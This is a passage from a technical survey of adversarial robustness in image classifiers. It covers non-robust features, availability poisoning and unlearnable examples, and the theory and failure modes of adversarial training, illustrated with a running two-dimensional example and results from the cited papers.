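Mouton and colleagues conclude that non-robust features raise accuracy on images like the training images and lower it when the images change. The chest X-rays in PneumoniaMNIST were an exception, because adversarial training didn't give the best accuracy on their corrupted versions. Adversarial training also changes other things about a network, so the differences in accuracy don't measure the contribution of non-robust features exactly. Most networks trained only on perturbed images did poorly on corrupted images, which is more direct evidence. This is what one would expect if the networks had learned fine details that blur and noise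 destroy.

Non-robust features might also mislead a network on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases among the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained adversarially at an L2 budget of 1. Both networks were right on 66.1% of the photographs and both were wrong on 19.6%. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0%, and the robust network alone was right on 4.3%, or 2,140 photographs. Across 17 comparisons with different architectures and budgets, this last share ranged from 3.1% to 5.3%.

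Zhang and colleagues argue that fine detail misleads the ordinary network in these 2,140 photographs. When they filtered out the higher frequencies, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of these photographs correctly. The same filter reduced its accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on the photographs that both networks had classified correctly. A stronger filter reduced its accuracy to 23.7% on the photographs that only the ordinary network had classified correctly.

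Part of this contrast comes from how they chose the groups. A network that is wrong on every photograph in a group can only improve when the photographs change, and one that is right on every photograph can only get worse. Borderline cases will switch between right and wrong even if the change has no particular connection with misleading features. Two ordinary networks with different starting weights would also disagree on some photographs, so some of the 4.3% has nothing to do with robustness.

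The cropping results also suggest that many cases are borderline. Zhang and colleagues cut 2% from the edges of each photograph and enlarged the rest to the original size. This removed 738 of the group's 2,140 photographs and added 873 others. Membership also depended heavily on the networks. Groups found with different architectures typically shared less than 15% of their combined members.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues combined the fine detail of a misclassified photograph with the coarse structure of a correctly classified one. The ordinary network assigned the combination to the misclassified photograph's wrong class in only 0.17% of cases. When they reassembled the misclassified photograph from its own two parts, the network gave the same wrong class 99.9% of the time. The effect of the fine detail in these photographs therefore depends on the image around it, a dependence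 they call spectral-spatial locking. So a pattern that predicts a class on average can have little effect, or a different one, in another photograph.

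## Training on fixed perturbed inputs that keep their correct labels

An attack can alter a photograph of a frog to make a classifier more likely to label it "horse". A new network trained on that photograph with its correct label, "frog", may learn to treat signs of a horse as evidence for "frog". Changing the label to "horse" can instead teach the network something true about horses.

### Renaming the classes

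Nakkiran derives this outcome from the fixed-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues without training another network. In that experiment, images of class y had the label y + 1, and the network trained on them still classified many clean photographs correctly. Subtracting 1 from every training label, with the first class becoming the last, gives every image its correct label back. Training doesn't depend on how the classes are numbered, so a network trained with the new labels would learn the same thing, except that each of its answers would also be reduced by 1. It would therefore assign many clean photographs of class y to class y − 1.

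By the original figures, such a network would assign 43.7% of clean photographs to the previous class and only 16.2% to the correct one. It often mistakes cats for birds and dogs for deer, although every training label was correct and the changes to the training images were too small to see.

The same conversion applies to perturbations that contain nothing useful. A network trained on Nakkiran's non-transferring L∞ perturbations with fixed targets assigned the shifted label to 75.9% of clean photographs. Training it on the same images with correct labels would therefore give 75.9% clean accuracy. The conversion doesn't work for random targets, because no renaming of the classes turns a random target back into the correct label.

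### The two-dimensional example with correct labels

In the running example, the attack now moves each input a distance ε towards the other class, along the source model's gradient direction u, and the input keeps its label y:

x′ = x − ε y u

The mean of class y moves to y(μ − εu), and the spread within each class stays the same. The best linear classifier for the perturbed data has the weights

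v = Σ⁻¹(μ − εu) = w − εΣ⁻¹u

These are the weights from the flipped-label case with the opposite sign, so each clean accuracy is 100% minus the earlier one.

| Budget ε | Accuracy on new inputs perturbed in the same way | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 87% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 6% |

At a budget of 0.3, the new model's direction is (1, −10.1). The sign is correct for x₁ but wrong for x₂, because the attack moved the average x₂ of each class past zero. Clean accuracy is 24%, which is 100% minus the 76% that the same perturbations gave with target labels. Accuracy on held-out perturbed data is 92%, so testing on that data would not reveal the problem.

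### Accuracy below guessing on CIFAR-10

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Liam Fowl and colleagues ran the experiment on photographs. They perturbed the images using a ResNet-18 as the source model and an L∞ budget of 8/255, then trained networks with five architectures on the perturbed images and their correct labels. The networks' accuracy on clean images was between 6% and 11%, compared with 92% to 95% after training on clean photographs. A ResNet-18 trained on images with random noise of the same size reached 90.5%, so small changes to the images don't cause the drop by themselves.

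The networks classified at least 99.9% of their perturbed training images correctly, but a ResNet-18 correctly classified only 6.2% of the unperturbed originals. Scores below the 10% expected from guessing suggest that a network had learned to recognise the classes but gave them the wrong labels.

The new network's mistakes support this reading. When the attack pushed each class towards one fixed target class, the network mistook clean images of the target class for the original class. For example, if the dogs in the training set carried features of cats, the network labelled clean cats as dogs.

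Fowl and colleagues then replaced the correct labels with the ones the source model gave the perturbed images. The ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 6.25% to 78.98%, and the other four architectures reached between 74% and 79%. To check whether the labels alone could explain the gain, they had the source model label photographs of house numbers with CIFAR-10 classes and trained new networks on those. These networks reached between 30% and 41% on CIFAR-10. That is well above guessing, so imitation of the source model may explain part of the recovery, as in Wallace's experiment with clothing pictures, but far from all of it.

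Another run used target labels and left out every photograph of a cat. The attack had pushed each class towards the class three places later in the list, so the training images labelled "cat" were all perturbed photographs of planes. The network still recognised clean cats. It could not recognise frogs, because the missing cat photographs would have been the ones labelled "frog". It tended to classify clean frogs as trucks, which was the label on the frog photographs in its training set. With no training images labelled "frog", it evidently classified these photographs by the visible animal.

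Two variations fit the permutation argument. Perturbations from an adversarially trained source model did little harm, leaving clean accuracy between 78% and 86%. On ImageNet, training on clean images gave 66.56% accuracy. An untargeted attack at 8/255 reduced this to 36.63%, and an attack with a fixed target for each class reduced it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the untargeted attack pushes images from many classes into a few, so the added features barely predict the label and the network ignores them.

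Clean images also easily override the false patterns that models learn from perturbed ones. When a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images were clean and the rest perturbed, accuracy was 85.34%, slightly higher than the 82.30% from training on the clean tenth alone.

### Perturbations that lower the loss

A perturbation can also spoil a training set by making its images easier to classify. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) proposed this to let people publish photographs that nobody could use to train a model without permission. They adjusted a network and the perturbations together so that both reduced the loss on the correct labels. They reasoned that a network learns from its errors, so it has nothing to learn from an image with almost no loss. A ResNet-18 trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images reached 19.93% accuracy on clean images when each training image had its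 own perturbation, and 16.42% when all the images in a class shared one.

Huang and colleagues also reported that individual loss-raising perturbations did not stop a network from learning, which contradicts the results of Fowl's group. Huang's attack used 20 steps and Fowl's used 250, but Fowl's group still measured an accuracy of only 16.53% with 50 steps. Fowl's group also found that the effect of untargeted attacks varies widely depending on which classes they happen to reach, which may partly explain the disagreement.

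The running example suggests that making the classes easier to tell apart isn't enough to do harm. If the perturbation moves each input 0.3 towards its own class along u, the new model gives x₂ more weight than it should, but its clean accuracy falls only from 98.7% to 98.5%.

The perturbation does harm when it predicts the labels better than the real features do. Suppose we set the coordinate x₃ from the earlier version of the example, which is zero on all clean inputs, to 0.3 for class +1 and −0.3 for class −1. A least-squares fit now has weights of (0, 0, 3.33), which reproduce every training label exactly. The model ignores x₁ and x₂, even though the training set contained nothing false about them, and gives every clean input a score of zero.

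### Simple shortcuts

Such a feature, which predicts the label in the training set but not elsewhere, is called a shortcut. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether harmful perturbations act as shortcuts by separating them from the photographs. They gave each perturbation the label of its image and fitted a linear classifier. It correctly classified 100% of both the loss-lowering perturbations and the targeted loss-raising ones, and 91.5% of the untargeted loss-raising ones. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the same kind of classifier was correct only 49.9% of the time.

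In one experiment, researchers generated faint noise that a linear classifier could sort by class, without using photographs or a trained network. Adding it to correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images reduced a ResNet-18's clean accuracy to 13.54%. A perturbation can therefore spoil training without containing any feature of the data. A linear network can learn a poisoned dataset but reaches only 46.53% on clean CIFAR-10, and *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proposes using this difference to detect such datasets.

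Loss-raising perturbations are also linearly separable, so linear separability doesn't distinguish the two kinds. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) instead tested what features the trained networks had learned. They froze every layer except the last and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean photographs. If a network has learned useful features but associates them with the wrong classes, this should restore much of its accuracy. In a separate test, they fitted a linear classifier to the perturbed images, removed the directions it used from every image, and trained a network on what was left.

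| Perturbations in the CIFAR-10 training set | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | With a new last layer | After removing the linear directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-raising, towards a fixed wrong class | 7.96% | 69.99% | 14.74% |
| Loss-lowering, one per image | 24.56% | 39.56% | 65.17% |
| Loss-lowering, one per class | 14.49% | 34.09% | 89.98% |
| Random pattern, one per class | 10.03% | 66.79% | 90.37% |

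A new last layer on an untrained network gave 35.97%, so the networks trained on loss-lowering perturbations had learned features little better than random ones. Each figure is the best result from any stage of training, so small gains over this baseline are less convincing. The 69.99% result is far above the baseline, and the features behind it kept improving throughout training, as expected from the permutation argument that the network learns to recognise the classes and only gets their names wrong.

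The random patterns are an intermediate case. Networks trained with them learned useful features in the first few epochs and later lost those features. The example with x₃ is similar. The first training step from zero gives weights proportional to (1, 0.2, 0.3), which still classify 85% of clean inputs correctly, and x₃ comes to dominate only later.

The last column shows that some shortcuts leave the information in the photographs intact. Removing a few directions from images with one pattern per class restored accuracy to about 90%, the same as when the researchers did this to clean images. With the loss-raising perturbations, it improved accuracy only a little.

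Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found a set of perturbations that spoiled training even though a linear classifier could fit only 39.58% of them. A two-layer convolutional network can separate these perturbations, so they may spoil training because they are simple for the network to learn, rather than because they are linearly separable.

### Why adversarial training limits the damage

If the harm depends on a fixed pattern, a training method that keeps changing the pattern should reduce it. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove a bound for adversarial training that covers both kinds of perturbation. Let x be a clean image and x′ its perturbed version, at most ε away. Then

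L(θ, x, y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x′ + δ, y)

The inequality holds because the maximum is taken over a set of changes that includes δ = x − x′. A model with a low loss everywhere within the budget around the perturbed image therefore also has a low loss on the original. Averaging over the data gives a bound on the expected loss on clean data.

The bound holds only if the training budget is at least as large as the perturbations. It also does not determine how low training can bring the right-hand side, which may stay high if the budget is too large.

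Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on several perturbed versions of CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 for both the perturbations and the adversarial training.

| Training set, with correct labels | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| Each image pushed towards a fixed wrong class | 15.70% | 84.18% |
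| Each image pushed further into its own class | 61.35% | 86.74% |
| One pattern per class, towards a wrong class | 9.40% | 86.37% |
| One pattern per class, towards its own class | 13.58% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 84.57% |

Adversarial training brought accuracy on every perturbed set close to the 85.18% it gives on clean photographs, so most of the remaining loss comes from adversarial training itself. Training with random noise instead of attacks barely helped, giving 17.32% on the first perturbed set. Fowl's group measured 83.01% after adversarial training on its own perturbations.

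In the two-dimensional example, with inputs pushed 0.3 towards the other class, the linear classifier that makes the fewest errors under attacks of size 0.3 has weights of about (1, −0.34). The weight on x₂ still has the wrong sign, but it is small enough that clean accuracy is 82%, compared with 24% after ordinary training.

### Where the protection fails

The bound covers only accuracy on clean inputs. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) show in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* that the model may still be vulnerable to attacks. They analyse Gaussian classes with one robust feature and many faint non-robust ones. Adversarial training with the same budget as the perturbations still produces the robust classifier when the perturbations push every feature towards the wrong class, but when they push every feature towards the correct class, it produces the same fragile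 classifier as ordinary training on clean data.

The example with x₃ shows how this can happen. Suppose x₃ is again 0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other in the training data, and adversarial training uses an L2 budget of 0.3. A classifier with weights of 1 and 20 on x₁ and x₂ and an enormous weight on x₃ does very well in training, because the attack must use nearly its whole budget to cancel x₃ and so leaves x₁ and x₂ almost untouched. On clean inputs, x₃ is zero and the classifier is 98.7% accurate, in line with the bound. But an attack on a clean input doesn't have to cancel x₃ first, so a tiny change to x₃ reverses the classifier's answer.

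Tao and colleagues prove that a training budget of 2ε always protects against this, because every image within ε of the original lies within 2ε of the perturbed one. In practice, they recommend a budget of about 1.5ε to 1.75ε.

Other failures occur when the perturbations exceed the training budget. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) designed perturbations that keep the loss low even during adversarial training. They note that these perturbations need a larger budget than the training attack, which could otherwise undo them. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues later obtained 87.07% clean accuracy from this kind of dataset using adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 and different settings. The same training gave only about 12% when a single pixel was altered in each class, with no limit on the size of the change. An L∞ budget limits how much the attack can change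 each pixel, so a large change to even one pixel can be far beyond what the attack can reverse.

A method called EntF perturbs images so that different classes share, or entangle, features. According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), it challenges the consensus that perturbations can hardly harm adversarial training when the training budget is at least as large as the perturbation budget. This need not contradict the 2021 bound. If the entangled classes are too hard to separate under attack, the adversarial loss stays high, so the bound allows the clean loss to be high too.

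## How adversarial training changes what a model learns

Adversarial training limited the damage from fixed perturbations. It recomputes the perturbation before every update, so the model learns from perturbations that an attacker could craft against its current weights.

### One training step

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ budget of 8/255. For each image in a batch, the attack starts at a random point within the budget and takes seven steps of 2/255 to raise the loss under the current weights, producing a perturbation δ\*. The training code then treats δ\* as a constant, computes the gradient of L(θ, x + δ\*, y) with respect to the weights, averages it over the batch and takes an ordinary gradient descent step. The label y stays correct throughout. Each update requires about eight gradient computations instead of one.

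Treating δ\* as a constant looks like a mistake, because the perturbation depends on the weights. Write the worst-case loss as

φ(θ) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

By the chain rule, a change in θ affects φ directly and also by moving δ\*. The second effect vanishes to first order. Since δ\* is already the worst perturbation, no small movement within the budget can raise the loss, and along the edge of the budget the loss is flat. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, makes this exact. If the worst perturbation is unique and the loss is smooth in the weights, then

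∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ\*, y)

A linear classifier with two classes allows a direct check. The worst L2 perturbation is δ\* = −εy w/‖w‖, so the worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(−y w · x + ε‖w‖)). Differentiating this formula gives the same answer as holding δ\* fixed:

∇φ(w) = −s · (y x − ε w/‖w‖)

where s is the probability of the wrong label at the perturbed input. Each step therefore adds a multiple of y x to the weights, as ordinary training does, and subtracts the same multiple of a vector of length ε that points along the current weights. In the running example, the best ordinary classifier has weights along (1, 20). With a budget of 0.3, the subtracted vector has an x₂ entry of 0.3, while y x has an average x₂ of only 0.2, so the weight on x₂ falls.

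The attack has to closely track changes in the model's weights. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, study a version of adversarial training in which the attacker and the classifier take turns responding optimally to each other. They prove that even a linear classifier may never converge under this procedure, although a robust equilibrium exists.

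In the running example, retraining to the optimum against perturbations computed from (1, 20) gives the direction (1, −10). The attack on that classifier pushes x₂ the other way, and retraining gives (1, 51). The next round returns to (1, −10), and the cycle repeats. Updating the weights in small steps avoids the cycle here because the worst-case loss of a linear classifier is convex in the weights.

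### When the attack falls short

If several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the worst-case loss can have a kink. Mądry and colleagues claimed that a step against the gradient at any one of these perturbations still lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a step can raise it, however small the step.

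In *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, Cevher (2023) gives a counterexample to the original proof's inference that, because the loss rises along the gradient, it must fall in the opposite direction. The largest value of θδ for δ between −1 and 1 is |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ attains it. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1 and therefore a step to the left, but |θ| has a kink at 0 and rises in both directions.

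Latorre and colleagues combined several of the worst perturbations to find a direction that does lower the loss, and robustness on CIFAR-10 rose faster early in training. Yet ordinary PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activity. They say current theory can't explain this, but the error in the proof apparently matters little in practice.

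An attack that misses the worst perturbation is a more serious problem. PGD finds only local maxima of the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum for an attacker confined to a smaller region, so the update still makes progress against that attacker. Their argument doesn't cover the rest of the perturbation budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a substantially suboptimal attack can make the weight update misleading, and notes that people usually stop the attack early.

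Adversarial training can fail badly when it uses the one-step FGSM attack. Mądry and colleagues compared three versions of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, attacking each with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The second network is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation and produces only a narrow range of patterns, so the network can learn to predict the label from the pattern. This is the same shortcut as in the previous section, although the perturbations here change during training. With smaller budgets, FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD and works reasonably well.

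The perturbation that maximises the cross-entropy loss can leave the model's answer correct even when another perturbation would make it wrong. In an example from Cevher's lecture, one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the model makes an error. Another gives the correct class 0.26 and the three other classes 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. The second perturbation produces a higher loss, but the model still chooses the correct class because it has the highest probability.

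Cevher describes an attack that avoids this by maximising the lead of each wrong class separately and keeping the most successful result. A network trained with ten steps of this attack had 45.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD at its best epoch and 45.4% at its last. With ordinary PGD training, that accuracy fell from 46.7% at the best epoch to 39.9% at the last.

### Small budgets and gradient penalties

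For a small budget, the first-order rule from the discussion of input gradients replaces the inner maximum with a formula:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖\*

Adversarial training is then ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the input gradient, measured in the dual norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove a version of this result for training on equal parts clean and perturbed inputs, where the penalty has weight ε/2. In their experiments, adversarial training and training with the gradient penalty corresponded closely.

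Drucker and LeCun introduced this penalty in 1991, long before adversarial training, to improve accuracy on new data. They called it double backpropagation because computing it takes one backward pass to get the input gradient and another to differentiate the gradient's size with respect to the weights. Their version penalizes the squared length of the gradient, so the pressure to shrink the gradient weakens as it gets smaller, whereas under the formula above that pressure stays constant.

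*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoids the second differentiation by computing the gradient's direction, treating it as fixed, and estimating the slope from the loss at two points along it. If the distance between the points equals the budget and the slope isn't squared, the clean loss plus this penalty equals the loss in one-step adversarial training.

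The approximation's accuracy depends on the model. It failed badly for the running example's ordinary classifier, which is very confident at the class mean. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 produces a less confident classifier, with weights of about (1.54, 1.30). For this classifier, the formula predicts that an attack of size 0.3 raises the loss by 0.086, and the actual rise is 0.111.

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) analyses a variant of adversarial training that penalises the change in the logits instead of the rise in the loss. Under conditions on the perturbation budget and step size, the multi-step version of this variant is equivalent to penalising the largest factor by which the network, linearised at the input, can stretch a perturbation. For a linear score, that factor is the length of the weight vector, which doesn't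 shrink when the classifier becomes confident.

*L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) repeats an earlier objection that a gradient penalty constrains the model only very near its training examples. Larger budgets should then defeat it. The results on this are mixed:

- *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) trained a Swin Transformer, a kind of vision transformer, on clean ImageNet photographs with a gradient penalty. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 4/255 was 51.58%, compared with 56.12% for the best adversarial training, at 60% of the computing cost of three-step adversarial training.
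- *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) computes perturbations from a linear approximation of the network. Training on them matched three-step PGD training for L2 budgets up to 2% of the input's length and 40-step training up to 1.2%, then fell behind.

The second group tested handwritten digits, for which Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3. As a vector, such a change can be nearly as long as the image, which is far outside the range where a linear approximation worked. But on ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, the gradient at the clean image seems to be enough to get most of the benefit of adversarial training.

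### The robust classifier in two dimensions

The classes in the running example have means ±(1, 0.2) and standard deviations of 1 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. The table gives the accuracy of four linear classifiers under an L2 budget of 0.3, and the angle between each classifier's gradient and the line joining the class means.

| Direction of the weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Angle to the line between the means |
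|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 20), ordinary training | 98.7% | 32.6% | 76° |
| (1, 1.64), robust Gaussian fit | 90.5% | 77.1% | 47° |
| (1, 0.85), adversarial training | 87.8% | 78.0% | 29° |
| (1, 0), x₁ alone | 84.1% | 75.8% | 11° |

The direction (1, 0.85) has the highest robust accuracy of any linear classifier, and minimising the worst-case cross-entropy leads to it. Setting the derivative to zero shows what has changed. The ordinary weights are Σ⁻¹μ, and the robust ones are proportional to

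(Σ + κI)⁻¹ μ

where κ depends on the budget and is about 0.30 here. The classifier therefore behaves as if each coordinate had an extra variance of 0.30. That barely matters for x₁, whose variance rises from 1 to 1.3, but it raises the variance of x₂ from 0.01 to 0.31. The precise coordinate now counts as a noisy one. It still has some weight, because using it a little is better than ignoring it.

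Theorem 2 of Ilyas and colleagues describes the same change for a different learner. This learner fits a Gaussian to each class by maximum likelihood while an attacker makes every input look as unlikely as possible for its own class. The theorem concerns a slightly relaxed attacker, whose budget holds on average over the data instead of for each input. The learner recovers the true mean, but its covariance becomes

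Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ) I + √( (1/λ) Σ + ¼Σ² )

When the budget is tiny, the number λ is huge and Σᵣ is close to Σ. As the budget grows, λ falls, the identity matrix I contributes more to Σᵣ, and the learned cloud becomes rounder.

The attacker does this by stretching each input's deviation from its class mean, and the learner fits the stretched data. With a budget of 0.3, λ is about 9.2. The attacker multiplies deviations by 1.10 along x₁ and 3.8 along x₂, so the learned variances are 1.21 and 0.147. The resulting classifier, shown in the second row of the table, relies more on x₂ than the one in the third row because its attacker tries to make inputs unusual instead of pushing them across the boundary.

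Theorem 3 concerns the gradient. A classifier's gradient is Σ⁻¹μ, and its angle to μ depends on how far the covariance is from round. If κ(Σ) is the largest variance divided by the smallest, the smallest possible cosine between the two vectors, over all choices of μ, is

2√κ(Σ) / (1 + κ(Σ))

Adversarial training lowers this ratio, which reduces the largest possible angle. In the example, the ratio falls from 100 to 8.2 and the largest possible angle from 79° to 51°. The theorem compares only these worst cases. If the class means differed only along x₁, for example, both gradients would already point along that line.

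Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as imposing a prior, a preference among features that doesn't come from the data. Which features the model prefers depends on the attack. Training against an L2 attacker, for example, makes the model treat all directions more alike.

The defense a model learns from adversarial training can be specific to its data. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a small network on handwritten digits with an L∞ budget of 0.3. Its first layer ended up using only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. These filters output zero for every pixel darker than a threshold, so an attacker can't change their output at a dark pixel without brightening it past that threshold. This works for digits, which are almost entirely black or white, but it would discard much of a photograph.

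### Gradients that resemble objects

Photographs have no exact counterpart to the line between class means, but adversarial training has a similar effect on networks that classify them. Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2019 that the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks outline the objects in an image, while those of ordinary networks look mostly like noise. Researchers call gradients that outline objects perceptually aligned. Kaur and colleagues found such gradients the same year in networks made robust by averaging predictions over random noise, so they aren't unique to adversarial training.

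The gradients of a robust classifier outline objects, and they can also be used to generate images. Santurkar and colleagues showed in 2019 that a single robust classifier is enough. They sampled a blurry starting image from a Gaussian fitted to one class, then used PGD with a large budget to raise the classifier's confidence in that class. The results were recognisable objects, and similar procedures filled in missing regions and sharpened blurred pictures. In ordinary classifiers, changes that a person can barely see are enough to produce high confidence.

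Recent work uses this property. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to measure distances between images, to find changes that alter a classification and make sense to a person. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses an adversarially trained classifier to guide an image generator towards a class. It argues that the gradients of such a classifier resist arbitrary manipulation because the attack in its training loss depends on them.

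Robust classifiers have useful gradients in practice, but the training objective doesn't guarantee them. A low worst-case loss limits how far the loss can rise across the whole budget, but it doesn't limit the gradient at any one point. For example, the rapid sine wave of Srinivas and Fleuret, with a height of 0.001, changes the worst-case loss by at most 0.001, however steep its slope.

The gradients do contain information about the data. In a model inversion attack, someone tries to reconstruct training images, such as the faces of particular people, from a trained model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that a model's robustness predicts how much such attacks recover. The gradients of adversarially trained face models showed the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face throughout the attack. These gradient images come from a single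 run, but the link between robustness and reconstruction is harder to dismiss as a matter of how the gradients look.

### Robustness off the data manifold

In 2023, Suraj Srinivas, Sebastian Bordt and Himabindu Lakkaraju proposed an explanation that, like the dimpled manifold account, treats photographs as lying near a curved surface. A gradient looks like noise when much of it points away from that surface. If a model is much more robust to changes off the surface than along it, its gradient must lie nearly along the surface. They show that the best possible classifier has this property if the surface includes only the parts of the image relevant to the label.

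In the running example, x₃ is a direction off the surface, and ordinary training can leave the weights at (1, 20, 20). The third weight contributes nothing to the score on clean inputs, but it makes the weight vector longer, which helps the attacker. Adversarial training therefore drives this weight to zero for any positive budget. With a budget of only 0.01, the weights become (1, 19, 0) and clean accuracy stays at 98.7%.

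At a budget of 0.3, training also suppresses x₂, a direction in which the classes really differ. Srinivas and colleagues describe a similar progression on images. With weak robustness, the model's gradients remain noisy. At an intermediate level, they come closest to those of the ideal classifier, estimated with generative models. Excessive robustness also makes the model less sensitive to changes along the surface, which reduces both its accuracy and its gradients' alignment with the ideal classifier's.

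*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks* also cites evidence for the converse, that training a model directly to have perceptually aligned gradients can make it more robust. It uses the account of Srinivas and colleagues as one possible explanation of its results but doesn't test that account separately.

### Feature purification

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li published a theory in 2020 that attributes a network's vulnerability to adversarial perturbations to what its individual units learn. In their setup, each input is a sum of a few features from a large set, plus noise. They prove that a two-layer network trained on clean data learns units that each respond mainly to one real feature but also contain a dense mixture of small amounts of many others. Adversarial training removes this mixture, a process they call feature purification.

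Suppose there are 10,000 orthogonal features, and ten of them are active in each input with values of +1 or −1. A unit has a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0.03 on each of the others. On an ordinary input, the small weights together contribute only about 0.09. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can change all the other features by 0.005 each in the right direction, which adds 0.03 × 0.005 × 10,000 = 1.5, more than the unit's own feature contributes. Deleting the small weights would hardly affect clean inputs and would stop this attack.

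As in the superposition account, a perturbation looks like noise because it blends many features. A robust network's gradient looks cleaner because its units no longer contain that blend. As evidence, Allen-Zhu and Li present images that activate units in CIFAR-10 networks, and the images look purer after adversarial training.

Later theory places more emphasis on which features a network learns. Elimadi draws on a 2025 analysis by Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li, in which data has a few strong, robust features and many faint, non-robust ones. Elimadi's small networks dropped their faint features under adversarial training, even at two sparsity levels where ordinary training kept all 100 features.

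A network can drop a feature without cleaning the units that represent other features. Elimadi also doesn't explain why the interference among the surviving features stays largely intact, as Gorton and Lewis had found. Under purification, we would expect this interference to fall. But these networks reconstruct their inputs instead of classifying them, so they are a weak test of the theory.

### Recognisable gradients and the model of the data

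It is tempting to conclude that a robust classifier has learned what its classes look like. Energy-based models, which assign each input a density proportional to exp(−E(x)), offer a way to state this claim. Grathwohl and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the logits fₖ(x) of any classifier define such an energy:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

Following the gradient towards lower energy should then lead to more typical images. Their group trained a network to model this density and classify images at the same time, and it became more robust.

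Adversarial training doesn't determine E(x). Adding the same function to every logit, as Srinivas and Fleuret do, leaves the worst-case loss unchanged too, but it can turn the implied density into almost anything. If robust networks have sensible energies, the architecture and the course of training must contribute.

Adversarial training determines differences between logits, which compare how likely an input is under two classes. In the running example, the true log-odds have the gradient (2, 40), but adversarial training gives about (1.54, 1.30), which understates the importance of x₂ by a factor of 30. The robust Gaussian fit also gives clean inputs a density about 2.4 times too low on average (geometric mean), because it spreads x₂ over a range where hardly any inputs lie. Both models have gradients closer to the visible difference between the classes than the correct model does.

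Recognisable gradients are good evidence that a network is insensitive to directions in which photographs don't vary. They don't reliably show that it has learned the differences between classes correctly, because suppressing a faint but real difference can also make a gradient more recognisable.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) tests networks without relying on how their gradients look. It examines a network's perceptual manifold, the set of inputs that the network accepts as examples of a class or description. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, samples from the set for "a photo of a bedroom" look like noise. In more robust networks, these sets have fewer dimensions and lie farther from random images. Robust networks therefore accept fewer images that no person would recognise, though a smaller set could still leave out many real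 photographs.

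## When adversarial training helps or harms accuracy on clean data

In the running example, adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 lowers clean accuracy from 98.7% to 87.8%. For the wide ResNet that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, it fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Raghunathan, Xie and Yang (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, point out that ordinary and adversarial training both reach 100% accuracy on the training set. The adversarially trained network can fit the data, but it generalizes less well to new photographs.

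An adversarially trained model that loses accuracy on clean data may have given up features that are useful but fragile, in which case more data won't restore the accuracy. Or it may have had too few examples to learn a function that is both accurate and robust, in which case more data should help.

### Giving up fragile features

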